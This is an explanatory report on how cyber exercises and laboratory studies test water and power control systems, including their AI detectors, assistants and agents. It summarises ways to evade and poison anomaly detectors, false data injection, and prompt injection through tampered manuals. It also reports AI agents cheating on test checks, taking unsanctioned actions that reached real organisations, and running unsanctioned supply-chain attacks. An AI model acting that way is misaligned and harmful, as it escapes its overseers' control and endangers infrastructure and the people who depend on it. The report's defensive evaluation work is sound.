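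The number of participants matters because a grid emergency involves many companies. PJM's *2025 Grid Exercise VIII* (2025), a notice from the grid operator for part of the eastern United States, lists gas, telecommunications and government partners alongside the electricity industry. Fernhollow could never test this coordination by itself, because the operator of a gas-fired power station needs to know whether its gas supply will continue, and both it and the gas company need a working phone line to discuss it.

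NERC released its report on 2 March 2026. The American Public Power Association describes it as a detailed review of both the distributed play and the executive tabletop, with recommendations for the electricity industry, other infrastructure sectors and governments. Gathering lessons from participants is a reasonable way to identify coordination problems, but it doesn't measure a utility's resilience. The 48% rise in participation shows the exercise's reach, but an organisation can take part and still perform badly.

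Participation in GridEx by small and medium utilities rose by 70%, according to MRO (2025), the body that oversees grid reliability in central North America. Utilities that missed the main event, or lacked the staff for a large exercise, could still use the materials afterward. They could practise their own plans, but someone would have to make up the other organisations' responses, which are much of what GridEx tests.

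### Live attacks on simulated systems

Locked Shields is the largest live exercise of this kind. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training centre in Estonia, has organised it since 2010. The 2026 round had more than 4,000 participants from 41 nations (CCDCOE, *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn*, 2026). Sixteen blue teams defended simulated national systems, including energy grids, air defence and electronic voting, while a red team in Tallinn attacked them in real time.

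Teams in NATO's Locked Shields 26 exercise had to detect attacks, work out what was happening, restore services, and deal with legal questions and strategic decisions, according to EIN Presswire's *Maryland cyber personnel strengthen collective defense during NATO Exercise Locked Shields 26* (2026). A live exercise like this produces evidence that a tabletop cannot, because referees can see whether a team that thinks it can isolate an infected network without cutting off the power station can actually do it.

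*Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO's Locked Shields 2026* (2026), a statement from LMT, a Latvian telecoms group with staff on the winning team, reports that the joint team of Latvia and Singapore came first, ahead of one from Germany, Austria, Luxembourg and Switzerland. The ranking only compares the teams with each other, so the winners could have lost half their systems if every other team lost more.

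The result also describes a team that may exist only for the exercise. *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Ukraine played in a joint team with Romania and Moldova. Teams generally mix people from the military, government and private companies, so their score is poor evidence of how the night shift at any particular power station would do.

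Simulation also understates how hard physical damage is to repair, because organisers can restore a wrecked virtual transformer in seconds. At a discussion of Cyber Shield 2026, a US exercise on the power sector, Tim Conway of the SANS Institute, a security training company, told reporters that attacks on the electricity sector can destroy equipment and cause longer outages that are harder to recover from. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the organisers fully integrated physical equipment into the exercise for the first time that year, after previously running it separately. With the equipment attached, defenders can at least check whether a command has moved something.

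Contests in Singapore went further by letting teams attack a small but working water treatment plant. *Gamifying ICS Security Training and Research* (Antonioli, Ghaeini et al., 2017) describes an early one, held in 2016 at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Six teams first trained on online puzzles and then attacked the plant, while several detection systems built by academics monitored it for attacks. The organisers scored the teams on several factors, including how realistic the assumed attacker was.

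A successful attack in such a contest is good evidence that a system is technically exploitable, because the attackers had to make a real process misbehave. But the contest provides little evidence of how people would respond, since the main defence was detection software rather than operators running a plant that serves customers. The plant has also supplied much of the data for laboratory experiments on anomaly detectors.

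### Operators who built AI agents

Crossed Swords, another CCDCOE exercise, gives more attention to attackers. It trains military headquarters and technical specialists in both offensive and defensive cyber operations. The 2026 round ran from 2 to 6 November, with more than 250 participants from over 40 countries, according to *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026).

The exercise included a new training stream in which participants built, deployed and evaluated their own AI agents for cyber operations. They used Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for giving approved defenders access to its cyber models, and the organisers emphasised human oversight. These details come from OpenAI's statement, as reported in Yeni Safak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* (2026). The report doesn't give figures for how often the agents succeeded, how often a person had to step in,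 or how the same operators performed without them. It shows that military staff can build and run such agents in an exercise, but not that the agents improved their performance.

The previous year's round included a rudimentary comparison. *Exercise Crossed Swords* (Dall and Hladky, 2025), a set of slides by the exercise's director and deputy director, describes a small experiment in which participants planned an operation first without AI and then with it. They used open LLMs that ran on a server of limited power and could draw on the scenario documents and NATO's planning manuals. The organisers concluded that AI could produce in seconds what would have taken people several hours to compile, but that it took expertise to ask for the right thing and to find errors and gaps in the answer.

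Groups planned first without AI and then with it, so they already knew the scenario when they used the AI. Suppose a group needs four hours without AI and then one hour with it. If knowing the scenario would have cut a second attempt without AI to two hours, the AI saved one hour, not three. Having half the groups start with AI would have separated the two effects. The planning time with AI must also include the time experts spend checking the output, or a tool that quickly writes bad plans will appear to save time. Dall and Hladky call this an initial experiment and do not claim a measured improvement in their slides.

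### Scripts, notice and scores

All of these exercises depart from real attacks in ways that affect what their results mean. Most of the departures have good reasons.

**Scripted pacing.** A three-module tabletop moves on to the second module even if the participants' response to the first would have ended the attack, because organisers want everyone to practise every stage. Live exercises have scripts too. At Immediate Response 2026, a US-Estonian exercise on simulated power and rail networks in May, the organisers placed the red team at separate sites so that the defenders couldn't see what it was planning. But they also kept "controlled objectives and outcomes", according to DVIDS's *Maryland Guard and Estonian partners defend critical infrastructure in dynamic cyber exercise* (2026). If the organisers decide in advance that part of the grid will fail, its failure isn't evidence about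 the defence, though the defenders' reaction to it still is.

The choice of attacks limits the result in a similar way. At the Cobra Gold 2026 cyber exercise in Thailand, which involved more than 150 people from eight nations, the red team used "a curated set of recent, common exploits" (Sprowl, 2026, *Integrated Operations*). The aim was to reproduce attacks that defenders are likely to meet, which is sensible for training but narrows the coverage.

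In a contest among many teams, the red team must also attack all of them in much the same way to keep the contest fair. If one of sixteen blue teams has forgotten to change a password, the red team cannot fairly abandon its plan and exploit the password for as long as it works, as a real intruder would.

The November 2025 GridEx was publicised well in advance. According to NERC, the E-ISAC announced in autumn 2024 that planners could register, and PJM was telling its members the dates by January. The SANS Institute also offered training for the event. Nobody could gather 370 organisations without notice, and a surprise test of control rooms across a continent might cause a real emergency. The exercise is meant as practice, which works better when people are prepared, and it also counts toward operators' continuing education.

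As in any announced test, response times are probably faster than they would be in a real attack. If Fernhollow contains the attack in 20 minutes with its best people in the building, that is weak evidence of how quickly two tired operators would contain it on a Sunday night.

Results from Locked Shields can overstate or understate how well teams would defend a real network. Teams had from 13 to 21 April to learn the systems before playing the exercise on 22 and 23 April, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), a European Union website. Knowing exactly when the attack would come helped them. But they had known the network for only nine days, while operators at a real plant may have worked there for twenty years and can sometimes tell from the sound of a pump that a reading is wrong.

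Much of the published evidence consists of participants' own assessments. Lt. Col. Bob DeLuca of the Maryland Air National Guard said that Crossed Swords 2025 let his unit "measurably improve" its planning, detection and response. DVIDS's *Maryland National Guard participates in Crossed Swords 25 with Estonian partners* (2026), the military news story that quotes him, gives no measurements. He may be right, but a unit that has spent two weeks in Tallinn has an incentive to report that the time was well spent.

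Participants' accounts are useful because logs don't record motives. A supervisor may have hesitated because she was afraid of being blamed, and she is more likely to admit it if nobody is grading her. Participants can also misremember, so it helps to collect both their accounts and the logs. A team that remembers calling the manager "straight away" can then see that the call came after 25 minutes.

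**Scoring rules.** Teams play to the score, and its weights can decide which team looks more resilient. Suppose one team keeps 90% of its services running but shares little information and gets 40 points out of 100 for collaboration. Another keeps 70% running and gets 80 points for collaboration. If services count for 70% of the score and collaboration for 30%, the first team wins 75 to 73. With equal weights and the same performance, the second wins 75 to 65.

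Locked Shields changed its scoring in 2025 to reward collaboration and resilience, according to CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025). Mart Noorma, the centre's director at the time, said the strength of the exercise lies in cooperation, even though the setting is competitive. The change makes sense for an alliance, because a country that withholds what it knows about an attack endangers its neighbours. However, scores from before and after the change are not comparable, and a higher score may reflect better reports to allies rather than steadier services.

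### How far AI was the target

As far as the accounts of organisers and participants go, hardly at all.

| Exercise | Where AI came in | Reported attack on AI |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's tabletop, June 2024 | An AI-enabled system was part of the imagined incident | In the discussion only |
| GridEx VIII, November 2025 | Not part of the published scenario outline | None |
| Crossed Swords 2025 | LLMs helped with planning | None |
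| Locked Shields 2026 | Not among the defended systems that CCDCOE names | None |
| Crossed Swords 2026 | Participants built and ran agents | None |
| Singapore contest, 2016 | Automated detectors watched the plant | Attackers faced the detectors, which were not necessarily learned models |

A good result in any of these exercises is therefore no evidence that an AI detector, assistant or agent can withstand an attack on it. The Singapore contest comes closest to testing this, because attackers had to operate while automated detectors were running. But many detectors of the period relied on rules that engineers had written from the physics of the plant, and evading those rules is a different problem from finding what a trained model fails to detect.

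Some proposals for new exercises also treat AI mainly as the attacker's tool. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, wants NATO to practise for a combined attack in which infrastructure fails while AI-enabled fakes compromise official messages to the public. At Fernhollow, the fake could be a recording in the director's cloned voice saying that the water is safe. A tabletop would suit that scenario well, because the main question is how customers can tell which message is real.

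In November 2026, NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber, Jean Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, spoke of the need to withstand disruption to AI-enabled capabilities, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify* (2026). The easiest way to exercise this would be for the white cell to switch off the blue team's AI halfway through and see how much slower the defenders become, but that only tests a loss everyone notices at once. Fernhollow has more to fear from an assistant that keeps running and gives wrong advice. To test that, the white cell would have to let the red team attack the assistant while operators are relying on it.

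## Laboratory attacks on the AI used in water and power control

Researchers have attacked the AI mostly in laboratories, and often on recorded data rather than live equipment. For water, many experiments use recordings from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a scaled-down plant at the Singapore university that held the 2016 contest. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) puts its output at five gallons (19 litres) of drinking water a minute. The recordings cover seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks, such as a falsified level reading that makes a tank overflow. Researchers train a detector on the normal days, check which attacks it catches, and then alter the readings to see whether an attacker could have hidden those attacks.

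### How the detector decides

Many of these detectors are autoencoders, neural networks that compress a set of readings and then rebuild the readings from the compressed version. An autoencoder trains only on normal data, so it learns relationships such as "when this pump runs, that flow rises" and rebuilds normal readings accurately but abnormal ones badly. Other detectors predict the next readings from recent ones. Both kinds measure the gap between the model's output and the actual sensor readings.

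For *n* readings *x*₁ … *x*ₙ and rebuilt values *x̂*₁ … *x̂*ₙ, the average squared error is

ε = [(*x*₁ − *x̂*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *x̂*₂)² + … + (*x*ₙ − *x̂*ₙ)²] / *n*

and the detector raises an alarm when ε exceeds a threshold θ.

Suppose Fernhollow's detector monitors four readings, each scaled from 0 to 1, at a tank five metres deep, and that θ = 0.0025. The true level is 3 metres, or 0.60 when scaled.

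| Readings | Inflow | Outflow | Level | Pressure | ε | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt by the detector | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.70 | | |
| Ordinary minute | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.0001 | No |
| Attacker reports 4.0 m | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.0101 | Yes |
| Attacker reports 3.4 m | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.0017 | No |

The detector catches a reading falsified by one metre but misses one falsified by 40 centimetres. Lowering θ to 0.0015 would catch both but cause more false alarms.

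For simplicity, the table keeps the rebuilt values fixed, but in a real autoencoder they change when the readings do. If an attack has pushed the outflow far above normal, the attacker can falsify the level and pressure to match a high outflow. The model may then rebuild a high outflow too, which shrinks the error. The false readings don't have to be close to the true ones as long as all the readings are consistent with each other.

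### Hiding an attack from a trained detector

The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2019 to 2021 and used neural networks small enough to run on a laptop. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) attacked an autoencoder whose alarm threshold was the 99.5th percentile of its error on normal training data. One in 200 normal sets of readings exceeds such a threshold. At one set a minute, that would cause about seven false alarms a day, so the detector averages the error over several time steps before raising an alarm.

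They assumed an attacker who was already inside the control network and could alter readings on their way to the detector. They compared three ways of hiding an attack:

- replaying readings from an earlier, normal day;
- searching an exact copy of the detector for false readings that keep the error low;
- without a copy, training a separate neural network on intercepted normal readings to make abnormal ones look normal.

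The data came from a simulated water network called BATADAL and from WADI, a water distribution testbed at the same university as SWaT. The table gives recall, the share of time steps under attack that the detector flagged.

| Readings the attacker can alter | Method | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No concealment | 60% | 68% |
| All | Replay | 0% | 7% |
| All | Copy of the detector | 14% | 7% |
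| All | No copy | 14% | 31% |
| One controller's | Replay | 36% | 64% |
| One controller's | Copy of the detector | 34% | 12% |
| One controller's | No copy, but can read all sensors | 34% | 36% |
| One controller's | No copy, reads only that controller | 39% | 45% |

Replay works very well for an attacker who controls every reading. With partial control, the replayed readings contradict the live ones. In one BATADAL test, replay raised more alarms than no concealment until the attacker controlled 40 of the 43 readings. The paper's results are more mixed than its summary, which gives a general rule that replay backfires below 95% control. Replaying a single controller's sensors reduced detection on BATADAL from 60% to 36%.

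The attacker needed only 4 of WADI's 82 sensors to cut detection from 68% to 12%. These percentages are shares of time steps, not of attacks. A detector that flags 12% of an hour-long attack still raises about seven minutes of alarms, and an operator may need only one. The average also doesn't show how many attacks the detector missed completely.

Erba and colleagues ran the detector live on the WADI testbed. It caught four of five unconcealed manipulations of the process, but none when the researchers falsified the readings to hide them. In this trial the attacker could alter every reading. The detector also gave two ten-minute false alarms in seven hours without attacks. The researchers didn't test a defence, but they note that authenticating all sensor signals would prevent this kind of tampering between sensor and detector, though it would disrupt normal operations somewhat.

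Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, set the attacker the stricter task of staying hidden for the whole attack. Their detector, an LSTM neural network, predicted the next readings on SWaT and added up the errors for each sensor separately. They merged back-to-back attacks, leaving 34, of which the detector caught 29. The attacker hid 27 of those 29, altering an average of 3.74 of 26 signals. Replay needed an average of 10.26 signals and failed more often.

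This attacker had an exact copy of the detector and an accurate model of how the plant would behave during the attack. Of the 27 attacks that evaded this detector, only 15 also evaded a second one that the researchers trained on the same data with the same design. An attacker who knows almost everything about the detector but doesn't have the exact trained model therefore does much worse. The researchers had tightened the alarm thresholds to make the detector harder to evade, but tested no other defence.

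A plant usually has simpler alarms too. SWaT has 23 fixed rules, such as one requiring an inlet valve to be open 12 seconds after a tank runs low. Jia and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of a similar predictive detector and let it alter any sensor or actuator value. The attacker changed sensor readings by up to 10% and switched some pump and valve states. This reduced the detector's accuracy from 89.40% to 28.84%, but the fixed rules caught 88.12% of the altered data.

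The researchers then let the attacker check whether data passed the rules, but not see the rules. The attacker adjusted the pump and valve states until the data passed, which limited the detector's accuracy to 39.56%. Fixed rules are worth having, but an attacker who can test data against them unnoticed can learn to satisfy them.

The drop in accuracy to 28.84% came mostly from false alarms rather than missed attacks. The detector still flagged 84% of the attack data, down from 86%, but its precision, the share of alarms that were real, fell from 96% to 12%. Overwhelming a tired night shift with false alarms could work just as well as hiding an attack, but it is a different method and much more visible.

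### Training detectors on generated attacks

One defence is to generate altered data and train a model to recognise it. Jia and colleagues tried this and got almost perfect scores when the test data was altered by the same amount as the training data. But on SWaT, models trained on 10% changes to sensor readings did no better than chance at detecting 1% changes.

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) reported a more encouraging result in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*. They used full access to one neural network to generate 112,480 altered records from the SWaT attack data, then trained three kinds of decision-tree model on a mixture of these records and the normal data. The best model was 95% accurate on the original attack data.

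Accuracy is a poor measure here because 88% of the test records are normal. One of the three models, a random forest, scored 88% without flagging any attack records. The best model flagged 34,060 of 53,900 attack records, or 63%, with no false alarms, which is respectable but much less impressive than 95% accuracy. The training samples were altered versions of the attacks in the test, so the result doesn't show that the model would recognise a new attack. The published results also don't compare detection before and after evasion, or with and without the generated samples, so they don't show how much the extra training helped.

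*Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) points out that earlier researchers adapted public attack datasets into a limited number of stealthy attacks on specific detectors. Dozens of papers on SWaT could therefore cover much less than their number suggests, because they reuse the same 36 attacks.

Newer work is at least changing the type of attack. Attackers in the older studies rewrote values from field devices, but the attacker in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) can leave those values alone and change when network observations arrive. A defence that only authenticates values might not stop this.

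### Poisoning a detector that keeps learning

Pumps wear and demand changes, so plants retrain their detectors on recent data, which gives an attacker repeated chances to poison them. In the Fernhollow example, the detector tolerates a level reading that is 40 centimetres too high. If such readings enter the next training set, the retrained detector may treat them as normal and tolerate another 40 centimetres of error. After three rounds under ideal conditions for the attacker, the reading could be 1.2 metres too high. Older, untampered data in the training set would slow this down.

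One research group published two papers with nearly opposite conclusions about how well this works. In both, the attacker controlled a single sensor and knew the detector's parameters and retraining schedule. The false readings went to both the controller and the detector, and only data that raised no alarm entered the training set.

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tried to poison an autoencoder-based detector so that it would miss ten SWaT attacks. They succeeded with only four, and only after making those attacks milder. Three of the four failed when the detector monitored two more related signals, and the last failed when they halved the alarm threshold. They concluded that such detectors are robust to poisoning.

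A year later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, tried seven attacks, each against detectors that looked at four different lengths of data. The simpler of their two poisoning methods succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations, meaning that an attack that would have raised an alarm before poisoning raised none afterward. This reversed the earlier result, probably in part because the later study recreated the attacks on normal data instead of using the original recordings, so an attack with the same number wasn't necessarily as extreme. Results that depend on such choices are a weak basis for trusting or distrusting a particular plant's detector.

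Poisoning was also slow. Kravchik and colleagues found that the attacker often needed more poisoned data than there was original training data, which leaves time for the process to drift or for an operator to notice. They tried three defences:

- Halving the threshold made poisoning harder and blocked several attacks. On SWaT, the threshold could go lower still without causing false alarms.
- Making the detector examine longer sequences also helped, and cost 2–4% of its detection score by the researchers' estimate.
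- Running two detectors with different sequence lengths raised the poison needed for one synthetic attack from 5 or 8 samples to 62.

Fernhollow could add a fourth by keeping a frozen copy of the original detector and comparing its alarms with those of the retrained one. The copy would become outdated, but if only the copy raised an alarm about the tank level, engineers would have a reason to investigate.

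*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compares eleven detectors on SWaT, using three families of attack on the training data and four limits on how much of it the attacker could contaminate. Detectors that performed well on clean data were not necessarily robust to these attacks, so a utility that chooses the detector with the best benchmark score may get one that is easy to poison.

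### False data in power grids

Grid operators can't measure everything, so they use state estimation, which calculates the voltages across the network that best fit the available measurements. A bad-data check then looks for measurements that disagree with the result. According to *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026), the choice of which generators run depends on these estimates, among other things that do. False data can therefore lead to wrong decisions.

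In a simplified linear model, the measurements *z* equal *Hx* plus noise, where *x* is the state of the grid and *H* describes how the state determines each measurement. The check looks at the residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, where *x̂* is the estimated state. Suppose an attacker adds *Hc* to the measurements, where *c* is the error the attacker wants in the estimate. The estimate becomes *x̂* + *c*, and the new residual is

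(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

which is the same as before. In plain terms, if two meters on a line both read 100 megawatts and an attacker changes one to 120, they disagree. If the attacker changes both, and every other measurement that depends on them, nothing disagrees. But this attack requires detailed knowledge of the grid and control of every affected measurement.

Researchers have been reducing how much an attacker needs to know by training neural networks on past SCADA measurements. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) describes an attacker that learns from the deployed sensors' past readings how power flows and voltages vary together, then alters only the channels it has compromised. The attack evaded ten machine-learning detectors 84.28% of the time on average, and two conventional bad-data checks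 83.45% and 86.02% of the time. The operator's estimate of where the load was on the grid was wrong by an average of 22.31%.

The detectors therefore caught roughly one attempt in six. If that rate applied independently to each snapshot of the grid, an attacker would have an 18% chance of evading detection ten times in a row (0.843¹⁰). Detection is unlikely to be independent between snapshots, because a detector that misses one false pattern will probably miss a similar one a moment later. A field test would need to report the time to first alarm.

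Defences have received less attention than attacks, according to *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*. Judging by its title, it looks for generated data that lacks the noise of real measurements. Another option is a moving target defence, which changes the grid's electrical properties so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) tests this defence on the assumption that the attacker can compromise up to half of the system's states, which would take a very capable attacker on a grid that covers several counties.

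### Learned controllers

An attack on a learned controller can cause harm directly, rather than hiding it as an attack on a detector does. Engineers sometimes design a controller from recorded data because they lack an accurate model of the equipment. If an attacker corrupts that data, the engineers may unknowingly build a controller that makes the system unstable.

In a hypothetical case, a controller corrects a tank level once per cycle, and one unit of command moves the level by one centimetre. The engineers should therefore set it to command one unit per centimetre of error. Poisoned data make it look as if one unit moves the level by only 0.4 centimetres, so they choose 2.5 units per centimetre. An error of 2 centimetres then becomes −3, then 4.5, then −6.75, and keeps growing until the tank overflows or a safety limit trips.

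*Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) gives a mathematical method for poisoning training data so that the resulting controller is guaranteed to be unstable. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) adds a way to conceal the poisoning by keeping the data's anomaly score unchanged. This score measures how unusual a set of values is, given how the values normally vary together. Screening the training data with it would therefore not reveal the poisoning.

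Both papers concern control systems in general, and neither includes a test on a power grid. The staged testing that CISA and its partners recommend for AI should catch the crudest cases, since the problem with the controller in the hypothetical example would become apparent within a few cycles.

### Operator assistants and the US energy testbeds

There is even less evidence about language-model assistants in control rooms. The main worry is prompt injection through documents and other outside material. *Skill-Inject* (2026) notes that even mature products such as GitHub Copilot and Microsoft Copilot have remained vulnerable to it. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) distinguishes instructions hidden in material a model retrieves from instructions an attacker sends it. At Fernhollow, the assistant might retrieve a tampered pump manual or summarise an email from a fake supplier.

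Both papers cover other uses of language models, so neither gives a success rate for injection attacks on an operator's assistant. Fernhollow's assistant can't send commands, so a successful injection does harm only if an operator follows its bad advice. A useful test would run the same emergency with and without the planted text, and count the wrong recommendations and how many of them operators acted on.

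The US Department of Energy has built two testbeds with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that could supply part of this evidence. The department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) introduced one of them, Mjölnir, in April 2026. Utilities and vendors upload a model used for energy operations, planning or grid management, and the platform runs adversarial tests on it. The tests estimate how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely or to leak sensitive data. They also assess how it performs after a failure or a compromise by an attacker. Different models face the same tests, so a buyer can see how much more robust one is than another.

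Stormbreaker followed in July 2026 and extends Mjölnir to language models and agents. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that conventional benchmarks change the model and hold everything else fixed, although a model's performance also depends on its instructions, tools and surroundings. Stormbreaker has two main methods:

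- *Configuration transfer* changes one or more components, such as the prompt, the tools or the environment, and measures the effect. Suppose an assistant gives safe advice in 18 of 20 runs, but in only 11 of 20 after it gains access to a document search. If nothing else changed, the search is the likely cause.
- *Limit discovery* makes a scenario harder until the model fails. The testers might give the assistant five simultaneous alarms, then ten, then twenty. This finds a limit for that kind of difficulty only, and an assistant that copes with twenty genuine alarms might still be fooled by one false manual.

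Neither announcement includes test results, so for now they are evidence of what the testbeds can measure but not of how well any model withstands attack. The department invites organisations to request a demonstration of Stormbreaker or to collaborate.

### What carries over to a working plant

The laboratory results are good evidence that a trained detector can fail against an attacker who studies it, but much weaker evidence about how often such an attack would succeed at a plant like Fernhollow.

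Attacks on the WADI and SWaT water testbeds that altered only a few sensors mostly assumed the attacker had an exact copy of the detector. The number of sensors can also be a misleading measure of difficulty, because an attacker may control ten readings by compromising one controller but need four break-ins to change four readings from distant pumping stations. Fernhollow's red team should therefore report how many controllers or network links it had to compromise and what it knew about the detector.

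In the concealment experiments, the attacker disturbed the process and separately sent the detector false readings that looked normal. Using one false reading to do both is much harder, because the controller also acts on it. Zizzo and colleagues describe earlier work in which the attacker had to do this. The researchers found no effective attack, even with full knowledge of the detector and of the plant's future states. It therefore matters where the detector gets its data. If Fernhollow's detector reads from a SCADA database, an intruder there can deceive it without touching the controllers. A separate, protected feed from the sensors would remove that option.

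Most of the experiments tested a detector alone, without a plant's other alarms. SWaT's fixed rules caught most of the altered data until the attacker adapted. The float switch proposed for Fernhollow's tank would be harder to fool. Jia and colleagues left open whether an attacker who evades both the detector and the rules could then break the plant.

None of these experiments measured what operators would do. Operators might notice that a tank level hasn't moved for an hour, or they might dismiss the seven minutes of alarms that a concealed attack still produces. Dismissal is fairly plausible, because the WADI detector raised about seven false alarms a day in its live trial.

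The SWaT experiments are also a poor guide to one of Fernhollow's worst scenarios, in which customers receive badly disinfected water. Zizzo and colleagues left the chemical sensors out of their detector because normal readings had drifted too far between the training and test periods. All seven attacks in the 2021 poisoning study falsified tank levels. Fernhollow would have to test whether its detector can learn normal chlorine readings well enough to flag false ones.

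## AI attackers and AI defenders in cyber ranges

Most of the experiments on detectors began with an attacker who could already alter readings inside the control network. To get that far, an intruder has to find machines, take over accounts and move from the office network toward the plant. Researchers now give these tasks to AI agents on cyber ranges, where an agent can fail or do damage without interrupting a real water supply.

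### Running an agent as a red team

An AI red-team agent is a language model connected to attack tools by a program called a scaffold. The model reads its objective and chooses an action, such as scanning the network for other machines. The scaffold carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. This repeats until the agent reaches the objective or uses up its token budget. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives an agent a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and lets it work alone.

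Suppose Fernhollow wants an agent to try to make a tank overflow on the testbed. The objective has to be one that a program can check, because there may be ten runs that each last all night, too long for a person to watch. The check also has to be hard to fake. AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with hidden strings to find, and all five tried shortcuts or prohibited actions, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If Fernhollow took the score from a level reading in the SCADA database, an agent could succeed by changing the number without moving any water. A float switch in the testbed's tank, wired only to the scoring computer, would be a better check.

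How much a failed attack shows about a target's security depends partly on the attacker's token budget. AISI caps each of its shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens, which makes models comparable but understates what they can do. Under that cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest of these tasks on every attempt, though each would take an expert an estimated eight hours or more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that without the cap, the model also solved the sixth every time. A red team that ran out of tokens on that sixth task could have wrongly concluded that the target was secure.

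Testers also need several runs, each on a clean copy of the range, because a model's choices are partly random and results vary between runs. If an agent succeeds in 30% of runs and the runs are independent, an attacker who can try five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵). On a live network, the first failure might alert the defenders, so the 83% applies only if failed attempts go unnoticed.

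A pass-or-fail score treats an agent that gets stuck on the first machine the same as one that stops just short of its final target. Many testers therefore also count the steps or stages completed. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier AI as the Attacker* (2026), a company-run study, scores how far a model gets through seven stages of an attack on an office network, with and without credentials. It averages this with a score for finding software flaws. If both scores ran from 0 to 100, a model with 90 and 10 would get the same average as one with 50 and 50, so a buyer would want to see each score.

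Isolation should be part of a cyber range's design, because in 2026 AI agents reached real organisations from misconfigured or poorly isolated tests. UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026) describes such incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports them in 10 out of 122 runs at the AI Security Institute.

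For Fernhollow, that means a testbed with no connection to the live plant or the internet, no shared passwords, and a cut-off switch that the agent can't reach. Written rules need these controls behind them because AISI reports that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through a target's suppliers) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. An isolated testbed can still include real equipment, since NLR's *Security of Artificial Intelligence* describes a cyber range at NLR that can connect to real devices.

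An agent in a range isolated from the internet can't look up a manual or download a tool as a real attacker would. Fernhollow could load the relevant manuals into the range beforehand.

### Two ranges without defenders

AISI's first two ranges are simulated networks in which experts arranged the weaknesses into a chain. The agent starts with access to the network and has to exploit the weaknesses in sequence. AISI acknowledges that these ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts.

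The larger range, The Last Ones, is a corporate network with a 32-step attack that runs from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across all ten, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The seven Mythos Preview attempts that fell short must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, just over half the attack.

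A month later, AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

Over a long chain of steps, a small gain in reliability per step can greatly increase the completion rate. If an agent completes each of 32 steps 96% of the time and a single failure ends the run, it finishes the chain in 27% of runs (0.96³²). At 98% per step, it finishes in 52%. Real agents can go back and try again, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows how a moderately better model could finish twice as often. With ten runs per model, chance could also account for some of the difference.

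AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at the limit. AISI expects larger budgets to improve the results further. There is less evidence about large budgets for some older models. AISI ran Claude Opus 4.5 fifteen times with up to 10 million tokens but only five times with up to 100 million, so a single lucky run affects the model's average more at the higher budget.

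According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a 100-million-token run cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. On this range, open models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months.

Cooling Tower, the other range, matters more for a plant like Fernhollow. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but AISI cautioned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking operational technology, because it had got stuck in the range's IT sections.

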